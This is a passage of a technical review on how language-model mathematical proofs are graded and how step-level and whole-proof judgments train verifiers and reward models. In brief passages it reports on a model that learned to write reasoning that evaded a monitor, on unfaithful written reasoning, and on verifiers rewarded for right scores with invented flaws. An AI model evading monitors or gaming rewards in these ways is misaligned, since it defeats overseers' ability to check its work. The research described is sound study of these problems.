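Even when every step is equally hard, first errors are most common early in a proof, because fewer proofs reach the later steps without one. Incorrect steps are most common near the end, because later steps can depend on earlier errors. Leaving out the valid proofs makes the hazard, which is the chance that a step contains the first error given that all earlier steps are correct, appear to rise through the proof, because every remaining proof contains an error somewhere.

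Zheng and colleagues report that many first errors fall in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH, and in steps 1 to 5 for the two olympiad sets. This is weak evidence that early steps are harder. Flawed GSM8K solutions average only 5.3 steps, so steps 0 to 3 make up most of a typical solution. On Omni-MATH, only 29.2% of flawed solutions have ten or more steps, so first errors beyond that point must be uncommon. The team also chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so this collection would not give the models' usual chance of making a first error at a given step after getting the earlier steps right.

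Zheng, Zhai and colleagues found a more informative pattern. Across 14 models, first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5, which they take as support for the idea that early divergence is the main cause of failure. If error-free proofs were equally likely to go wrong at every step, first errors would be most common at step 1, because fewer error-free proofs remain at each later step. The peak therefore shows that the opening steps were safer than the ones that followed. The decline after the peak is ambiguous, because fewer proofs reach the later steps without an error and many solutions have already ended. The positions of first errors also can't show that an early error does more damage than a late one.

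Pandit and colleagues plotted all incorrect steps in their Hard2Verify collection and found that errors tend to appear in the middle of solutions. Their rules count steps that build on an earlier error as incorrect. This would make the count rise at first and then fall as the shorter solutions end, even if a solution with no errors so far were equally likely to go wrong at every step. The collection has a label for every step, so anyone with the data could calculate how that likelihood changes from step to step.

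In that collection, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. If each solution had ten steps and the chance of a first error were the same at every step, that chance would have to be about 25% for 4 in 72 solutions to be fully correct. An average of only about 2.8 steps would then come before the first error, well under half. So either the model's first errors came later than a constant chance would predict, or it wrote many correct steps after them. A verdict on the whole proof shows neither pattern, and recording only the position of the first error would miss the correct steps that follow it.

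A falling hazard can be misleading too. If 50 proofs are on easy problems with a hazard of 5% at every step and 50 are on hard problems with a hazard of 40%, the combined hazard is 22.5% at step 0, 18.5% at step 1 and 15% at step 2. It falls because the proofs on hard problems fail sooner, which leaves mostly proofs on easy problems, even though the hazard for each group stays the same.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this for curves that relate an agent's success rate to task length. For a common family of these curves, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk of failure produces exactly the same curve as a risk that falls as the agent works. The curve alone therefore cannot show that the risk falls, although some analysts had taken such curves as evidence that it does.

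Zhao also tested whether a model is equally likely to fail at the same step when the task is longer. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, had to start from a given number and repeatedly multiply and add, using lists of numbers in the prompt. The first 24 steps were identical in the 24-step and 48-step versions. Among runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8% failed in the next six steps of the 24-step version, compared with 13.4% in the 48-step version. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause most of the difference, based on a further comparison.

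Later steps were riskier on this task. The share of runs that got all 48 steps right was 50 to 63 percentage points lower than a constant hazard would have given. The result may not carry over to proofs, because these are chains of arithmetic whose length is set in advance. But it is a good reason to check before combining short and long proofs in one hazard curve.

### What kinds of errors models make

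A first-error index shows where a proof fails but not what went wrong. Kong and colleagues sorted failed attempts at their 245 undergraduate and doctoral problems into ten error types in four groups.

| Group | Type | What the model does | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Wrong intent | Misjudges whether the claim is true, or which direction to prove | 27 | 36 |
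| Strategy | Misinterpretation | Solves a different problem | 14 | 12 |
| Assumption | Unjustified assumption | Adds a condition that the problem doesn't give | 10 | 16 |
| Assumption | Misapplied theorem | Uses a theorem without establishing its conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Reasoning | Logical leap | Asserts an important intermediate result without proof | 13 | 41 |
| Reasoning | Circular reasoning | Assumes what it is trying to prove | 4 | 11 |
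| Reasoning | False claim | States an incorrect formula or fact | 8 | 18 |
| Reasoning | Computational error | Calculates or counts incorrectly | 1 | 11 |
| Structure | Incomplete argument | Omits a case or a key derivation | 1 | 10 |
| Structure | Citation error | Cites the wrong earlier step for a true statement | 1 | 8 |
| Other | | | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | | 94 | 177 |

GPT-5.5 made slightly fewer strategy errors than the weaker model, 41 compared with 48, but they made up a larger share of its failures, 43.6% compared with 27.1%. The share is larger because GPT-5.5 made far fewer errors of other kinds. Reasoning errors were the weaker model's largest group, at 45.8% of its failures, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had 83 fewer failures in total, and reasoning errors account for 55 of that difference and strategy errors for only 7. This comparison assumes that both models made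 the same number of attempts, and GPT-5.5's total is consistent with one attempt per problem.

Each failed proof gets only one error type. If a model sets out to disprove a true claim and then makes a calculation error, the proof probably counts as a strategy error, so the table may understate how often models make calculation errors.

An automatic verifier identified the failures, and some of them may be valid proofs. At the verifier's error rates in a separate test, about 36 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures would be valid. The true number is probably lower, because the team chose hard-to-judge proofs for that test. Kong and colleagues don't report who sorted the failures into types, or how often two people would choose the same type.

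On research-level problems, Schmitt and colleagues found that logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions and false implications, were the most common kind. They appeared in 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers, while every other kind appeared in fewer than 20%. The question authors also recorded achievements, which an error location or a low mark would not show. They found creative ideas in more than half of GPT-5.4's solutions.

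### What only the whole proof shows

A proof can fail even if every step is correct. Suppose the task is to prove that a whole number *n* is even exactly when *n*² is even. A model writes *n* = 2*k*, calculates *n*² = 4*k*² = 2(2*k*²), and concludes that *n*² is even. Each step is correct, but the model has proved only half of the claim, because it never shows that *n* must be even when *n*² is. A labeler who judges each step on its own will find no error to mark, unless the protocol has a rule for omissions, but a grader who compares the whole proof with the task will see that half of it is missing.

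A model that misreads a problem can also write a proof that fails even though every step is valid. In one example from Kong and colleagues, the problem concerns all *x* with |*x*| > *M*, but the model considers only *x* > *M* and so misses the large negative values. Its steps could still form a correct proof of a different theorem. In a circular argument, too, each inference may follow from the one before it, and a reader finds the fault only by tracing a premise back to the conclusion.

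A grader can judge a whole response with certainty without checking its steps. Dekoninck and colleagues, who run the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, ask models to prove claims that recent papers have shown to be false, so any supposed proof must contain an error. A response gets 0 points for claiming to prove the false statement, 1 for changing the statement without saying so, 2 for acknowledging a change or a failure to prove it, and 3 for pointing out that it is false.

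In the August 2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and reported that it couldn't prove it in the other 91. This is useful evidence about whether a model passes off a failed attempt as a proof. A model that always declined to prove the statement would score 66.7%, and no open model on the platform scores higher than that.

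Whole-proof verdicts are also better for ranking models, because adding trivial steps raises a model's share of correct steps but won't turn a flawed proof into a valid one. In Pandit and colleagues' results, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest shares of correct steps, but GPT-5 was further ahead when only completely correct solutions counted.

### Marks at the USA Mathematical Olympiad

Scores on the same contest in successive years give a rough measure of progress. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six proof problems worth 7 points each. The best model released before the 2025 contest scored just below 5% on it, or about 2 of the 42 points, according to the 2025 study *Proof or Bluff?*, as cited by Dekoninck and colleagues. On the 2026 contest, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, GPT-5.4 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4%. The other four models in the published results scored between 44.6% and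 60.7%.

For the 2026 contest, three models served as judges, marking each proof against a scheme that the team had revised by hand. The combined mark was the lowest of the three. People then reviewed every solution, although for the long calculations in two geometry problems they mostly relied on the issues that the judges had found. For the three contestant models with detailed results, this review changed the overall percentage by no more than a point. Individual judges were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone would have given Claude Opus 4.6 66.1%, compared with 47.0% after human review.

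An error of 19 percentage points could easily change a ranking, but it can't explain a rise from 5% to 98%, and one year's contest is unlikely to be that much easier than another's. Small differences are less reliable. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 is little more than one point out of 42, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn against using such small contests to compare models.

Other contests have produced similar results. At the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, official graders gave 86% to the open model DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, which ran with additional proof-writing software. That score would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

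*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports how five models did on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where only a complete argument could earn 7 points. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, while the weaker models did not solve problem 3 in any of 18 runs. The software around a model also affected its marks, so the mark for a proof is evidence about the model and its software together. GLM 5.2, an open model, scored 20.7 points in its provider's own agent software and 32.0 in AutoFyn, a different agent system.

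A model can earn near-perfect contest marks and still fail to prove many other results. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the USAMO but only 64.5% on the undergraduate problems from Kong and colleagues and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. Their verifier probably rejected some valid proofs, but these scores still leave far more room to distinguish strong models than its USAMO mark does. MathArena has retired its contest problems, partly because the best models had become too good at them.

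### The written proof and the computation behind it

Annotators who label steps and graders who mark whole proofs both judge the written solution. The model's computation may have worked quite differently from the written steps, as Yeadon and colleagues note, citing research from 2023. The jump from *x* = −827 to *x* = 73 is a visible example. The written equation can't have produced the second number, so the model must have found or remembered it some other way. The same mismatch could be present but harder to notice in a solution without an obvious jump.

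*RFEval* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by giving it deliberately flawed reasoning. Each flawed argument is meant to be 90 to 150 words long, sound confident, contain a critical error that leads toward a chosen wrong answer, and stop just before the conclusion. If the model then gives the wrong answer, the flawed text probably influenced it. If it gives the right answer and points out the error, its writing and its answer are consistent. But if it gives the right answer while appearing to accept the flawed argument, something other than the written reasoning determined the answer. This kind of test is harder to apply to proofs because the problem already states the conclusion, so there is no different answer to watch for.

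A verifier's explanation can be misleading in a similar way. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven verifiers 50 sound physics solutions and changed only the answer presented as correct. Given a false answer, the verifiers raised 199 new objections, and in 165 of these (82.9%) they placed the error in a step before the conclusion. Those steps hadn't changed, so the false answer must have prompted the objections. Looking for a mistake is reasonable after learning that the answer is wrong, but a reader who saw only the step number would think that something in that step had led the verifier to object.

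Written reasoning may reveal more when the model has to use it to reach the answer. Yeadon and colleagues cite *MonitorBench*, a 2026 study in which readers could tell less from a model's reasoning when a planted hint mainly affected the final answer than when another condition also shaped the intermediate steps. They also cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to write reasoning that evaded the monitor. Step labels that show no errors are therefore weaker evidence about the underlying computation if the model was trained to satisfy a similar check.

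This limits what we can learn from the error types. Kong and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 can commit to a wrong direction before it starts the real derivation. The written proof may well begin that way, but the model could have spent a long time trying to prove the claim and decided it was false only after failing. Likewise, a high hazard at step 3 describes the text, not necessarily the third stage of the model's work.

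A sound proof is valid however its author found it, and mathematicians also leave false starts out of their papers. How a model found a proof matters when someone uses that one proof to predict how the model will do on the next problem. A record of complete proofs on new problems is better evidence for that prediction, because it doesn't depend on the text showing how the model found them.

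## What each judgment is worth for selecting and training models

Researchers collect judgments of solutions largely to build verifiers, which can improve other models. A verifier can pick the best of several attempts at a problem, or supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Both uses also test whether the location of an error is useful information. If it is, a verifier trained on located errors should choose better solutions, or train better models, than one trained on verdicts about whole solutions.

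### Three training signals

Researchers call training on judgments of steps "process supervision" and training on judgments of results "outcome supervision". Outcome supervision can mean either checking the final answer or judging the whole solution. An example from Uesato and colleagues shows the difference. The problem asks how many face masks someone uses every two days if they go out three times a day and change masks twice on each outing. The model correctly finds 6 masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by 2 and gets the correct answer, 12.

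| Signal | Judgment of this solution | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | Correct | A program that compares 12 with the known answer |
| Verdict | Invalid | Someone, or a verifier, to read the reasoning |
| Step labels | First step correct, second step incorrect | A reader who also records where the reasoning fails |

Only the last two signals are available for a proof of a stated claim. However, most of the experiments used problems with final answers and measured success by those answers, so their results may not fully apply to proofs.

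### Reasoning errors in grade-school mathematics

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, now obsolete, on grade-school math problems. They trained one version to imitate human solutions, which they count as process supervision. They had another version write 96 solutions to each problem, starting with five worked examples in its prompt, then trained it on the solutions with the right answer and repeated the cycle. The two versions had similar rates of wrong answers, 22.3% and 23.5% respectively. But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of those from the version trained on final answers contained reasoning errors, compared with 11.4% from the version trained on human solutions.

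These rates fell when a reward model, trained to score solutions, chose among the 96 attempts. The table covers the versions that were trained with reinforcement learning and used a reward model to make the final choice.

| Starting point | Reward during reinforcement learning | Wrong answers | Reasoning errors behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
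| Five worked examples | Reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues emphasize the contrast between 12.4%, which they give as the best result for reinforcement learning on final answers, and 3.8% for their best process-based method. But only the 3.8% model had learned from human solutions before reinforcement learning began. When a model rewarded for final answers also learned from human solutions first, it reached 3.7%. The human solutions therefore seem to explain much of the contrast. The raters disagreed too often for the differences among the last three rows to be meaningful.

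The second row is more surprising because rewards from a model trained only on final answers still cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. This kind of reward model's judgments matched human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched labels based on final answers, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

One reason is that training on final answers gives every step of a solution the same label. If a solution first goes wrong at step 4 and ends with a wrong answer, steps 0 to 3 are also labeled incorrect. A model given only those steps has no error to detect and may well rate them as correct, as a human labeler would. This can't be the whole explanation, because the team found a similar pattern for the last step alone, where the answer is visible. They suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for the model than checking the answer by working it out.

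They also warn that the effect may depend on the problems, because a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer in grade-school mathematics. This is not rare in the olympiad problems Zheng and colleagues collected, so training on final answers there would probably teach a reward model less about steps.

### The same solutions with different labels

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues tested selection on 500 harder competition problems. For each problem, a verifier trained on step labels chose one of 1,860 solutions, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. It scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. This slightly favors short solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82 and twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference, with 77.6% of choices correct.

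On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from per question, the step-trained verifier also picked the right answer more often (72.9%) than one trained on final answers (63.8%). Choosing the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time. But the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. The step labels came mostly from convincing wrong solutions, while the final-answer verifier was trained on a set of unselected solutions about ten times larger, so the result can't show how much of the advantage came from the labels.

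A smaller experiment removed this difference. The team took up to 200 solutions per problem and used their large step-trained verifier to label them, counting a step as wrong if the verifier gave it more than a 20% chance of being bad. They then trained small verifiers on the same solutions with three kinds of label:

- step labels up to the first wrong step;
- a verdict, which was "correct" only if the large verifier found no wrong step;
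- a check of the final answer.

The same judge, using the same threshold, produced both the step labels and the verdicts on whole solutions, so the step labels added only the location of the first error. Verifiers trained on the step labels chose right answers more often than those trained on the verdicts, at every amount of training data. The verdicts were better than final-answer checks because a right answer reached through bad reasoning did not count as correct.

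This remains the closest comparison of the two units, but the labels came from a model and the verifiers were small. A selected solution counted as a success if its final answer was right. The experiment also did not use the verifiers to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it shows that locating errors helps a verifier learn to select solutions but does not show that step labels produce better reasoners.

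Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of 2022 to the amount of data. In their experiments, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as the data grew. They also estimate that each label was about 2.6 times as useful when annotators labeled mostly convincing wrong solutions instead of random ones.

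### Why the location of an error helps

The team's explanation is credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a long attempt caused it to fail. A verifier that is told only that a ten-step solution is wrong has to infer from many other examples which step caused the failure. A first-error index identifies that step directly.

The advantage of step-level annotation should be largest on hard problems, where almost every attempt fails and another "invalid" mark adds little information. As a rough measure, if a flawed solution is equally likely to have its first error at any of ten steps, locating that error provides about 3.3 bits of information beyond the "invalid" mark.

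| Share of attempts that fail | Information in the verdict | Average added by the first-error index |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 bit | 1.7 bits |
| 95% | 0.3 bits | 3.2 bits |

These figures assume that the index is correct. Two experts who reject the same proof often locate the error at different steps, so a real index adds less than the figures above, and a badly wrong one can mislead the verifier.

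Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. Many teams use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. If the reward is a verdict and every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. Step labels could still distinguish the attempts, and so could partial credit, such as marks of 0, 1, 1 and 3.

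### Choosing among candidate proofs

Partial credit is clearly better than right-or-wrong verdicts for picking the best of several imperfect proofs. Ma and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. The team's machine grader, ProofGrader, chose proofs that averaged 4.14 points out of 7, while a version of o3 that gave only right-or-wrong verdicts chose proofs that averaged 2.48. Always choosing the proof with the highest expert mark would have averaged 4.62.

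Pass/fail verdicts can't rank the proofs that pass. If a grader accepts three proofs that deserve 7, 5 and 2 points, picking one at random yields 4.7 points on average, while picking by accurate scores yields 7. If the grader rejects all 16 attempts, its verdicts give no basis for choosing among them, even when one is nearly complete.

The gap between 2.48 and 4.14 comes from more than the scale, because ProofGrader also had reference solutions, a marking scheme and five runs. Scoring without the reference solutions or marking scheme did significantly worse than scoring with a marking scheme. The measure of success also favors scores because it counts partial marks, but choosing a proof marked 4 over one marked 1 doesn't help someone who needs a complete proof. With 29 problems, replacing one chosen proof marked 0 with one marked 7 changes the average by 0.24 points, so a gap this large is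 more reliable than a small one would be.

ProofGrader did better with 80 separate gradings than two methods that compared proofs directly. One was a tournament in which o3 compared every pair, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 proofs. The other was a knockout format, which needs fewer comparisons.

Ma and colleagues combined the two judgments by having a model give a verdict and list the key errors before it scored the proof. The average distance from the experts' marks fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points for o4-mini, but rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3, the strongest grader in the comparison. Listing errors first may help a weaker grader organize its reading and may commit a stronger one to an early mistake, but the experiment does not show whether this explains the results.

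None of these graders had been trained on step labels. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used two small verifiers that had been, one on the human labels in PRM800K, which cover solutions with final answers, and the other on labeled proofs. On 30 International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems, the verifier trained on proofs picked a correct proof more often as the number of candidates grew, while the PRM800K verifier stayed close to chance. Step labels can therefore help to select proofs, but labels from final-answer problems may transfer poorly.

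### Rewarding a verifier for the right reason

A team can train a verifier with a reward that depends only on its verdicts. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes training with this kind of binary reward, along with a second model that judges whether the verifier's writing is fluent. A verifier trained this way may learn to reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into the same weakness with scores. Their verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the reward depended on the distance between its score *s*′ and the expert's score *s*:

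reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

A verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score got full reward even if the flaws it listed did not exist. The team therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, also between 0 and 1.

Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5. A verifier that also scores it 0.5 but reports a nonexistent problem earned 1 under the old rule, and earns 0 under the new one if the meta-verifier rejects its analysis. A second verifier that finds the real problem but overestimates its severity and scores the proof 0 earns 0.5 under both rules, so it now earns more than the first verifier if the first one's analysis is rejected.

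The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. A test of scores alone would have missed this gain in the explanations. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, the same kind of judge that had supplied the reward, so part of the rise may reflect a better fit to this kind of judge.

Shao and colleagues used both judgments when searching for proofs. They kept the 64 candidate proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that had found problems. The model then wrote a revised proof for each pair, using the listed problems to guide its repairs. With this search, the model earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The team does not report the same search without the listed problems, so we can't tell from this result how much they contributed.

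The model that writes the proofs also earns reward for judging its own work. The quality of the proof counts for 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof and claims it is perfect gets nothing, but it can get the 24% by correctly explaining what is wrong.

Kong and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward more directly. They trained one verifier with a reward that depended only on its verdicts, and another with a reward that also depended on the location and explanation of each error. On 94 held-out proofs, balanced F1 for the verdicts was 61.5 before training, 66.4 with the first reward and 69.0 with the second.

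| Reward | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Verdict, location and reason | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |

As expected, the improvement is on flawed proofs. The two rewards are the same for a valid proof, because there is no error to locate. For a flawed proof, the richer reward gives explanations the same partial marks as VerifierBench.

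The rise from 67.3% to 72.1% could easily be chance, because the test used only 94 proofs. If half of them are flawed, the rise amounts to about two proofs, and a rate near 70% measured on 47 proofs has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Testing both verifiers on the same proofs makes the comparison only somewhat more precise. The balance of the training examples mattered more here than how detailed the reward was. Adding more expert labels later lowered the score to 66.4, because most of the new examples were flawed proofs, and adding repaired, valid proofs then raised it to 79.1.

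Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues combined the two judgments in one reward, with 70% of the weight on step labels and 30% on the verdict. Suppose the last two steps of a six-step proof are wrong. A verifier that flags only the final step gets 0.65. One that flags every step gets 0.30, because its verdict is right but it recognizes none of the correct steps. A reward based only on the verdict would give both verifiers the same score.

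Their labels came from Lean. A model wrote each step in ordinary prose and in a formal version, and the first step whose formal version failed was labeled the first error. With equal training, the resulting 4-billion-parameter verifier scored 72.8 for its verdicts on Hard2Verify, compared with 63.1 for the verifier trained on PRM800K. On Zheng and colleagues' problems with final answers, the PRM800K verifier scored higher, 83.0 to 74.9. Both verifiers used the same mixed reward, so the results compare sources of labels. They do not show whether giving steps 70% of the reward is better than giving them none.

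The team also tested whether learning to solve problems teaches a model to check proofs. A model rewarded for right final answers labeled every step correctly in 48.3% of held-out proofs, which was within the margin of error of its score before training. The verifier trained on labeled proofs reached 74.7%.

### Limited gains in reinforcement learning

A common objection to process rewards is that they add little to final-answer rewards when training the model that solves the problems. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report figures that support this objection in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. They used GRPO with final-answer rewards and added a process reward model only when every attempt at a problem had failed, which is when step scores should help most.

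| Training | AIME | Average of five other tests | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 66.3% | 59.2% |
| Final answers only | 23.3% | 70.9% | 63.0% |
| With a standard model trained on step labels | 16.7% | 67.4% | 59.0% |
| With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, trained on far more step labels | 31.1% | 69.7% | 63.3% |
| With the new reward model | 38.9% | 70.7% | 65.4% |

The standard step-trained model removed all the benefit of the final-answer rewards, and the larger one barely improved on them. One likely reason is that a reward model can err consistently in one direction. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step scores may reward solutions that are fluent but wrong. It proposes adjusting the step scores of wrong solutions to reflect how these solutions compare with one another, instead of raising the reward for all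 of them.

Noise in the labels is another reason. Labels based on a model's completions of a solution can mark a false step as correct, because the model may later correct the error. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) first used a language model to discard completions that succeeded only by correcting the step in question. They then trained the reward model in several rounds, and between rounds they replaced labels that differed strongly from its predictions.

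Cleaning the labels helped much more with finding errors than with choosing solutions. Balanced F1 for locating the first error on Zheng and colleagues' problems rose from 30.4 to 44.3 after the first stage and to 57.4 after the second. When the reward model had to pick one of eight solutions, the share of right answers rose from 71.5% to 75.9%. Before cleaning, this was worse than generating a single solution, which gave 72.7%. After cleaning, it only matched taking the most common answer, which gave 75.8% without a reward model. Xie and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so their work supports noise as a cause of poor process rewards but does not show that cleaning fixes them.

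Formal proofs avoid this kind of noise. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) take both rewards from Lean, which accepts or rejects the whole proof and marks the first step that fails.

Gan and colleagues' own reward model allows for mistakes that a solution later corrects. For each step, it estimates the chance α that the step breaks a sound argument and the chance β that it repairs a broken one. If *p* is the probability that the argument was sound before the step, the probability afterward is

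*p*′ = *p*(1 − α) + (1 − *p*)β

Suppose *p* is 0.95. A likely mistake, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.05, lowers it to 0.19. A convincing correction, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, raises it back to 0.91. Each probability depends on the one before it, so a label for the final result also adjusts the estimates for earlier steps, and the model can learn from both step labels and final-result labels.

This method had the best average in the reinforcement learning experiment, 2.4 points above final-answer rewards. But the whole gain comes from AIME, a US competition with only 15 questions per exam. On the other five tests, the average was 0.2 points lower than with final-answer rewards, so the result is only partial evidence against the objection.

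The team also trained its reward model on each kind of label separately.

| Training labels | Choosing a solution | Finding the first error | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Outcomes only | 74.2 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

Gan and colleagues found that outcome labels alone were nearly as good as step and outcome labels together for choosing solutions, but combining them greatly improved error finding. This seems to conflict with Lightman and colleagues' finding that step labels were better for selection, but Gan and colleagues took their step and outcome labels from different collections. A language model had also filtered out doubtful outcome labels, which makes the remaining ones closer to judgments of the reasoning than to simple answer checks.

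*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares step-level and outcome rewards in a half-billion-parameter model and finds a gap of about 10 percentage points in accuracy. That is a difference of four or five answers on its 45 test problems, and each accuracy figure comes from a single training run.
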